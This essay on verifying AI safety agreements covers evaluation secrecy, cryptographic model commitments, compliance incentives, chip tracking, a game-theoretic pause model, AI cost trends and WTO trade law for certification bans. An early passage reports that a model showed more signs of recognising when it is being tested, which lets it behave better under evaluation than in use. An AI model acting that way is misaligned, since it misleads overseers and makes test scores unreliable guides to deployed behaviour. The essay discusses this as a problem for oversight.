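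Harack and colleagues warn that developers can "teach to the test" when the test is public, and advise governments to keep part of theirs secret. Secrecy helps, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra in its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score does little to predict how it will behave in a hospital or a bank, even if the developer has been honest.

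Engineers are closer to solving the narrower problem of proving that the model tested is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas within chips where a tester could run agreed tests without seeing the model's weights. Harack and colleagues propose adding a neutral data centre that the rival countries would build and guard together. Each developer's computers would produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that bind the developer to a file's contents without revealing them, and the neutral centre could later check the real files against these codes. A government could then be fairly sure that nobody had switched the model. It still wouldn't know whether the test measured anything important, and Scher and Thiergart say the science of testing AI is in its early stages.

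Released models are easier to check, because a foreign researcher can open an account and try one on the first day. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine all of it, but the developer can't recall copies that have already been downloaded. A model that a company uses only internally may never be available to outsiders.

A fund could avoid much of the gaming by paying developers the same amount for giving outside testers early access, whether their models score well or badly. Developers would then have less reason to hide a bad score. The testers could inspect a model more closely after a bad score, and the regulator could then decide whether to delay its release.

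### Why a company might comply

Governments sign the agreements, but companies usually decide whether to break the rules. Suppose a company can save $20 million by skipping a safety test, and inspectors catch half of the companies that skip it and wrongly penalise 5% of those that don't. A penalty would deter the company from skipping the test only if it cost the company at least $20 million ÷ (0.5 − 0.05), or about $44 million.

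The penalty can also be too large. If certification is worth $10 million more to an honest company than it costs, the company will stay in the scheme only while its expected loss from wrongful penalties is below that. If inspectors wrongly penalise 5% of honest companies, the penalty can't exceed $200 million. If they wrongly penalise 20%, the penalty would have to be at least $67 million to stop cheating and at most $50 million to keep honest companies in, so no penalty would work. Improving the inspectors' accuracy may therefore be better than raising fines.

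Trade penalties on a whole country are poorly targeted at a company that breaks AI rules. If a country loses $500 million of business and the offending company accounts for 5% of it, the company loses $25 million and other exporters lose the other $475 million. To make the offender bear more of the loss, the government would have to fine it or revoke its licence. The government would also have to want to find the offender. Employees can help identify it, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well because both have a long record in other fields.

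Companies also influence what governments believe they can check. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to track advanced chips, such as inspections, company statements or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called this "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, an association member, had privately said they could do it. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

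CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, an independent September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks are affordable, would give investigators leads and would raise smugglers' costs, but have significant shortcomings. The smuggling is large enough to justify some spending on them. Trade data reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* suggest that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia, which would be 100,000 chips at about $30,000 each.

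### Gan's model of a pause that runs out of time

Even good inspections may become inadequate as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months. Both continue safety research and keep adding chips, and either can secretly resume development. If monitors discover this in time, the other country resumes too and the race restarts.

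Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly without an answer gets 3.2. If p is the chance of catching it in time, its expected payoff from cheating is

3.2p′ + 1.0p, where p′ = 1 − p.

Cheating stops being worthwhile once this falls to 2.5, which happens when p is about 32%. The time available matters because discoveries arrive at random. If monitors make m discoveries a month on average and have T months to act, then

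p = 1 − e^(−mT).

Reaching 32% therefore requires m = 0.383/T. Half the time means twice the monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs each country 27m, and each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing. Cooperation is supportable when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains:

27 × 0.383/T ≤ 1.5, so T must be at least 6.9 months.

If the follower cheats, T is the time it would need to catch up with the paused leader, minus any delay before the leader can restart. Gan sets that delay to zero in the main example. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and needs less time to catch up. The visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout the pause.

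| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost overtakes the gain at month 18.9, assuming the follower always has 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader. In a second version, both countries also do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. Gan's simulation suggests this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a joint pause by 32%, so he lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. This makes pausing more valuable, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

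Halving the cost of monitoring gives the longest result, month 31.8. The game stops applying then, without cooperation having broken down, because a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the pause ends and the leader restarts as planned at month 36.

### Which assumptions set the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations and didn't estimate them from data. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one matters.

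| Change to the main example | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |
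| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

The speed of AI development hardly matters. The cost of monitoring determines whether an agreement is possible, and the assumed danger matters just as much. Gan's simulation starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, but the game uses milder risks. With the simulated risks in the game, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, because pausing brings less benefit.

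The game also assumes that briefly overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains much less by cheating than the game assumes.

The dates are therefore poor forecasts, as Gan acknowledges. The argument that the time to respond shrinks as chips accumulate is stronger. Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, but an agreement could also limit new chips, which would make the response time shrink more slowly.

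In this model, the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence also leaves a country that cheats with a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. A government that thinks one secret project could be disastrous would probably reject the minimum.

Gan's minimum detection rate at the start is one discovery every 31 months on average. A power meter that can flag training within a day is far faster than that, provided inspectors know where to put it. Much of the difficulty would be in finding undeclared sites.

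### How long losing chips or models hurts

Detecting a violation in time achieves little if the violator no longer needs what the penalty would take away. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which could score 75% on a hard science test for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Within 18 months, a newer OpenAI model could do the same for a small fraction of a cent.

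At that rate, the annual cost of running a service would fall from $13 million to $1 million in a year. A country cut off from a hosted model might soon be able to afford a substitute. It might not get the full saving, though, because the cheapest model may come from the supplier that cut it off. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because the newest models are becoming cheaper as well as better. Continued access to the newest model may therefore remain valuable as a reward even as access to today's model loses value.

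These estimates cover the cost of running models, but training is getting more efficient too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a rule that applied only from that level up would have missed them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. If that continued, a project that needs 60,000 chips today would need 10,000 next year and fewer than 2,000 the year after. It would then be too small for satellites to find reliably, and its owner would have much less to fear from losing future chip deliveries.

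Chips still matter a great deal, and Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A country that loses its supply keeps the chips it already has, so the penalty starts slowly. If the country starts level with rivals that double their computing power every six months, it will have a quarter as much as they do after one year and a sixteenth after two. That would badly damage a long research programme, but might come too late to stop a nearly finished model. Losing access to a hosted model, by contrast, disrupts users immediately and matters less as they find replacements.

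Neither penalty can remove what a country has already copied. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. Cutting off a violator's access to American companies' services would stop it from collecting more answers, but would not undo the training of its existing models.

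The dispute also affects how long a pause could last. In Gan's main example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work, including through copying. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. If that share were only 41%, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months, and cooperation could be sustained only until month 2.5. If the American official is right about distillation, a paused United States would have more time to respond to Chinese cheating than if Chinese companies had mostly closed the gap through their own research.

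## What trade law permits

The 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including the United States, China and the EU, have promised to keep their markets open to one another on agreed terms. A ban on AI services and AI-made goods from uncertified countries, like the one in the International AI Organization plan, would break several of those terms, so the importing government would need an exception to justify it.

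Trager and colleagues argue in a legal appendix that such controls are "prima facie" (at first sight) compatible with trade law because of its exceptions for safety, health and security. WTO judges have interpreted these exceptions in several disputes, and the one about shrimp gives opponents of the ban their best argument.

### The rules a ban would break

Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a member that gives an advantage to one country's goods must give it to every member's like goods. Germany would break this rule if it admitted ultrasound scanners from certified countries but turned away nearly identical ones from an uncertified country. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, also prohibits most import bans, even those that treat all countries alike.

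Online AI services come under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). It has its own most-favoured-nation rule, but a country has to open its market to foreign suppliers only in the sectors it has listed. Most of these lists date from the 1990s and don't mention AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (Chander, 2021) argues that they can still cover it, because GATS applies to services whatever technology delivers them. At least 77 countries have made some promise to open their data-processing markets. A complete ban on foreign AI services could break such a promise, since a WTO panel treated American restrictions on foreign online gambling as a quota of zero.

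A promise about data processing doesn't open every market to AI. An app that diagnoses skin cancer would probably count as a health service, so a country that had never opened its health sector could shut out all foreign suppliers of such apps. But shutting out only the uncertified ones would break the most-favoured-nation rule.

Lawyers also disagree about whether generative AI is a good or a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* argues for treating it as a service. The answer matters because the WTO's agreement on technical standards covers only goods.

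### When a ban counts as a technical standard

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets governments set product requirements for safety, national security and other legitimate aims, as long as the requirements don't restrict trade more than necessary. It calls for governments to use international standards where suitable ones exist. Trager and colleagues suggest that the International AI Organization could write such standards. Having them would help a government defend its rules, because the agreement presumes that a safety requirement based on a relevant international standard isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

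For its rules to count as an international standard, the organisation would probably have to be open to every WTO member. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO's appeal judges refused to treat one group's rules as an international standard because countries could join the group only by invitation. A few like-minded governments could start an AI certification scheme more quickly by themselves, but their standard would carry less legal weight.

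The agreement also covers only rules on a product's characteristics and related production methods. A required test of the model inside a scanner easily falls within that scope. A demand that the exporter's government license its data centres has little to do with the scanner, so a panel might judge a ban enforcing that demand under GATT alone. Rules about the product can raise legal problems too. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) examines how the EU AI Act's bans on certain systems, such as those for social scoring, may conflict with WTO rules.

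### Protecting life and health

GATT and GATS let a government break their usual rules when this is necessary to protect life or health. Trager and colleagues list four factors that WTO panels consider: how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to that aim, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They expect the danger from AI to count heavily in favour of a ban, but acknowledge that how much the ban contributes to its aim, and what alternatives are available, depend on how governments design it.

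A government wouldn't have to prove that most scientists share its fears. In a dispute over asbestos, the appeal judges said a country could rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it was "qualified and respected". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this to AI safety. But the ruling supports AI measures less than it first appears to, because doctors had known for decades that asbestos causes cancer, while nobody has observed an AI catastrophe.

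The ban's contribution to safety may be harder to prove. An ultrasound scanner won't cause a global disaster, so banning imports of it would reduce that danger only by pressing the exporting country's government to regulate other companies. The complaining country could point out that trade pressure has often failed.

It could also suggest testing each scanner instead of banning them all. In a similar example from Chander, a country that banned automated decisions on insurance claims would have to explain why it couldn't copy Germany, which allows such decisions but makes insurers offer human review when a claim is refused. The best defense of an AI ban is that some dangers arise while a company is training a model, before there is any product to test. This defense works well for frontier models but badly for scanners.

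### What the shrimp rulings mean for certification

A measure that protects health can still violate trade law if a government applies it unfairly. Both agreements prohibit "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in similar conditions, as well as disguised protectionism.

In 1998, the United States lost a WTO dispute brought by India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand. An American law banned shrimp from countries that the US government hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles, which can drown in shrimp trawlers' nets. In practice, a country had to make its trawlers use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the law fell within an exception for conserving natural resources, but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly.

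American officials required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, whatever the local conditions. They negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not others. They gave fourteen countries in and around the Caribbean three years to adapt and more help with the devices, while the complaining countries got four months.

The United States had also refused shrimp caught with suitable devices if it came from a country without a certificate. The judges found this hard to reconcile with protecting turtles, and thought the United States was more concerned with making other governments copy its rules. Their reasoning is the strongest legal argument against the AI ban. A careful scanner company in an uncertified country is in the same position as a trawler captain who used a suitable device, and Trager and colleagues openly intend the ban to change what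 governments do.

The United States then revised its guidelines, and in 2001 it defeated Malaysia's challenge to them. The WTO's appeal judges said that a country could make market access depend on foreign programmes being "comparable in effectiveness" to its own. The country had to negotiate in good faith, but it didn't have to reach an agreement first, because requiring one would have given every country in the talks a veto.

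The 2001 ruling supports Trager and colleagues on the general principle of certifying countries. But the revised guidelines also admitted shrimp caught with the devices in uncertified countries, so the judges did not approve a scheme that punished careful producers for their government's failings.

A government could make an AI import ban much easier to defend legally by admitting products from companies that proved they had met equivalent standards. It would also need to accept foreign laws that differed from its own but worked equally well, and offer every country similar negotiations, help and time to adapt. An international certifier would help, since the 1998 ruling criticised the United States for running certification alone. But certifying countries was meant to give companies a reason to lobby for national AI laws, and careful companies would have less reason to do so if they could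 qualify by themselves.

The importing government could reply that AI companies are harder to check than trawlers. Inspectors need legal power to enter a laboratory and demand its records, and in a country without a regulator, perhaps nobody has that power. A panel might accept this argument for frontier developers, but it would be less likely to do so for a company that had adapted a small medical model and was willing to let foreign auditors examine it.

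### The security exception

GATT also lets a country take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, such as during war or another "emergency in international relations", or when the action concerns trade that supplies a military. The United States has long argued that each country may decide for itself when this exception applies, including in 1985, when Nicaragua objected to an American trade embargo.

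A WTO panel first ruled on the exception in 2019. Russia had stopped Ukrainian road and rail traffic bound for Kazakhstan from crossing the Ukraine-Russia border, and claimed that the panel could not review a security decision. In its report, *Russia* (2019), the panel decided it could check whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted in good faith. Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that the panel's definition of an emergency also covered latent conflict and "heightened tension or crisis".

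An American ban on Chinese AI might therefore qualify for the security exception, especially if it covered systems with military uses. A ban on scanners from Peru because Peru had no licensing law almost certainly wouldn't, since there is no crisis between Peru and the United States. The panel also warned governments against relabelling ordinary trade interests as security interests. A certification scheme applies to both friends and rivals, so the exception would cover only part of it.

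A separate clause allows trade measures that countries take to meet their United Nations duties on peace and security. If the Security Council ordered members to stop trading in uncertified AI, the ban would be much easier to defend legally. But the United States, China or Russia could veto the order.

### Lower tariffs as a reward

Rewarding countries with lower tariffs can break the most-favoured-nation rule, just as a ban does. An exception called the Enabling Clause lets rich countries charge developing countries lower duties if they do so without discrimination. India brought a case testing the clause's limits after the EU gave tariff preferences to Pakistan and eleven Latin American countries to help them combat illegal drugs.

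In 2004 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that donors could offer extra tariff preferences to only some developing countries in response to a particular development, financial or trade need, as long as every developing country with that need could get them. Donors had to establish the need by an objective standard, such as recognition in an international agreement, and lower tariffs had to be a suitable way to address it. The preferences also couldn't place unjustifiable burdens on other WTO members.

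The EU lost because it had named twelve countries and left no way to add another without amending its regulation. It also hadn't published any criteria for choosing or removing them.

A tariff discount for countries with approved AI rules could easily avoid those mistakes if the donor published the requirements and let any developing country apply. The donor would have more trouble showing that the discount met a development need, because it would want the rules largely for its own protection. It could argue that poorer countries need better regulators and that export earnings would help pay for them, but lower duties on goods such as shirts would fund AI inspectors only indirectly.

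The EU's GSP+ scheme relies on a similar argument, and no WTO panel appears to have ruled on it. An AI condition would be easier to defend if many countries had already ratified an AI safety treaty that the EU could add to the scheme's list of conventions.

The Enabling Clause wouldn't allow the EU to offer the discount to Japan or Britain, which aren't developing countries. The clause is therefore of little use for influencing most countries with advanced AI industries.

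### What trade agreements already say about AI

Some newer agreements mention AI directly but require little. Under the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, governments promise to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for safe and responsible AI, so a government would break the promise only if it did almost nothing.

Clauses on data and software are stricter. Many agreements prohibit governments from blocking businesses that want to send data abroad, though they usually allow exceptions for legitimate public aims. A government that banned hospitals from sending scans to an uncertified foreign model would probably have to show that the restriction was no greater than necessary.

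Other clauses limit when governments can demand source code. Under Article 19.16 of the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government can't require access to the source code of foreign software, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of sale. Regulators can still demand this material for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided they guard against unauthorised disclosure.

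Suppose a Mexican regulator wanted to check an American company's medical AI. The article would probably apply as follows.

| What the regulator asks for | Would Article 19.16 allow it? |
|---|---|
| Permission to test the model through ordinary user access | Yes, because the regulator doesn't need the source code |
| Training code after a suspected accident | Yes, as part of a specific investigation |
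| Training code from every developer before sale | Doubtful, because a blanket demand may not count as a specific inspection |
| The model's weights | Unclear, because weights are numbers and may not count as source code |

Mexico could therefore run a basic safety test, but the agreement might not allow the deeper inspection that a licensing system needs. Mexico could still invoke the agreement's general exceptions, including one for protecting health, if it showed that the inspection was necessary.

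Critics have found the same weakness elsewhere. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) points out that regulators need source code for essential audits. Kushe (2026), in *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, warns that the agreement's largely reactive exceptions could leave Indian regulators without the power to audit algorithms proactively. Irion (2021) argues that source-code clauses would also cover the interfaces that outside auditors use. If so, auditors who need more than ordinary user access could find even testing difficult.

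Governments could solve most of this with an exception that clearly covered routine inspections before release. *Source code provisions and evolving exceptions in economic agreements* (2025) describes how such exceptions have been changing as governments respond to AI. In 2023 the Biden administration withdrew support for source-code and data-flow clauses in WTO talks to leave Congress more room to regulate technology companies.

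### Who can enforce the rules

Whether a ban is legal matters less if nobody can enforce a ruling against it. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. According to Kanth's *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (2026), the United States did so for the 98th time in June 2026, rejecting a request from 130 members. The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) gives the American explanation that the WTO hasn't dealt with fundamental US concerns about how it settles disputes.

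A government that loses before a WTO panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did this in February after a panel ruled on some of its tax credits.

The EU, China and other WTO members have set up an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* describes the arrangement's first decision, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries. China could therefore get a binding ruling against a European AI ban. The United States hasn't joined the arrangement, so it could block a binding ruling against an American ban by appealing.

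WTO members made little progress on repairing the system at their March 2026 ministerial conference in Cameroon, which ended without an overall declaration or agreement on their main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). They also failed to renew a 28-year-old ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that 164 members had agreed to an extension but Brazil and Turkey blocked it. In principle, a government could now charge customs duties on AI services delivered online and set lower duties for safer ones, though lower duties for only some countries would still be subject to the most-favoured-nation rule.

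Recent American tariffs suggest that WTO law barely restrains the largest economies. The Trump administration's emergency tariffs went far above the limits the United States had agreed to in the WTO, and when the US Supreme Court struck them down, it applied American law rather than WTO law.

Small countries have trouble enforcing even a clear ruling in their favor. Antigua and Barbuda won its case against the American online gambling restrictions, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it up to $21 million a year in retaliation. That was far too little to make the United States open its gambling market. A small country hit by an American AI ban would probably have the same problem.

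WTO rules matter more to the EU, which wants other countries to obey them and has agreed to arbitration. Legality could also affect who joins a safety club, because governments unsure about joining would have a good excuse to stay out if the WTO had found the club's rules protectionist.

### A waiver, a willing group or bilateral deals

WTO members can waive WTO rules for a particular scheme, and they have done so for one that closely resembles AI certification. The Kimberley Process certifies that rough diamonds haven't funded rebel groups' wars, and its participants ban trade in them with non-participants. In 2003, WTO members granted a waiver to protect these bans from legal challenge.

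An AI waiver would give governments the clearest legal protection but would be very hard to get. Formally, three-quarters of the members (125 of 166) can approve one, but in practice they decide by consensus. A failed request could also weaken a government's legal defense. The EU asked for a waiver for its drug-related tariff preferences in 2001, saying one appeared necessary, and the appeal judges later cited this against its claim that the preferences were already legal.

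An agreement among willing members is more realistic. Sixty-six WTO members have begun applying an agreement on electronic commerce among themselves, according to BusinessEurope's *14th WTO Ministerial fails to deliver key business priorities* (2026). Adding such an agreement to the WTO's own rules is harder because it requires consensus. Kanth's *MC14 ends with no outcomes on key issues; IFDA bid blocked* (2026) reports that members at the 14th Ministerial Conference failed to agree on adding one on investment.

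A group of willing countries could share safety standards and penalise its own members under terms they had accepted. But it couldn't remove the rights of countries that hadn't signed, which are the ones a certification ban would penalise.

The group could legally offer its members easier access instead. GATS lets a country recognise another country's licences if it gives others a fair chance to negotiate similar recognition. Members could accept an AI service that a fellow member's regulator had approved, and require a separate test for services from other countries. If that test took six months, companies from member countries would have a valuable advantage, but careful companies from elsewhere could still enter the market. This would put less pressure on non-member governments than a ban, but would be much easier to defend under the shrimp rulings.

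Two governments could also reward each other through a bilateral trade agreement. *Legal Architecture and Design for Gulf Cooperation Council Economic Integration* (2019) explains that a free trade area must remove barriers on "substantially all" trade between its members, with looser rules for developing countries trading among themselves. Two rich countries therefore couldn't legally cut duties for each other on just a few products in return for an AI law. The EU and Japan could instead add an AI safety chapter to their existing trade agreement and let either side suspend some benefits if the other stopped enforcing its AI law.

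Governments may sign narrow deals anyway, as the United States has done in its recent tariff negotiations, and other countries may decide that filing a complaint isn't worth the trouble. Such a deal would be quick to arrange, but its legal weakness would give either government an easy excuse to abandon it.
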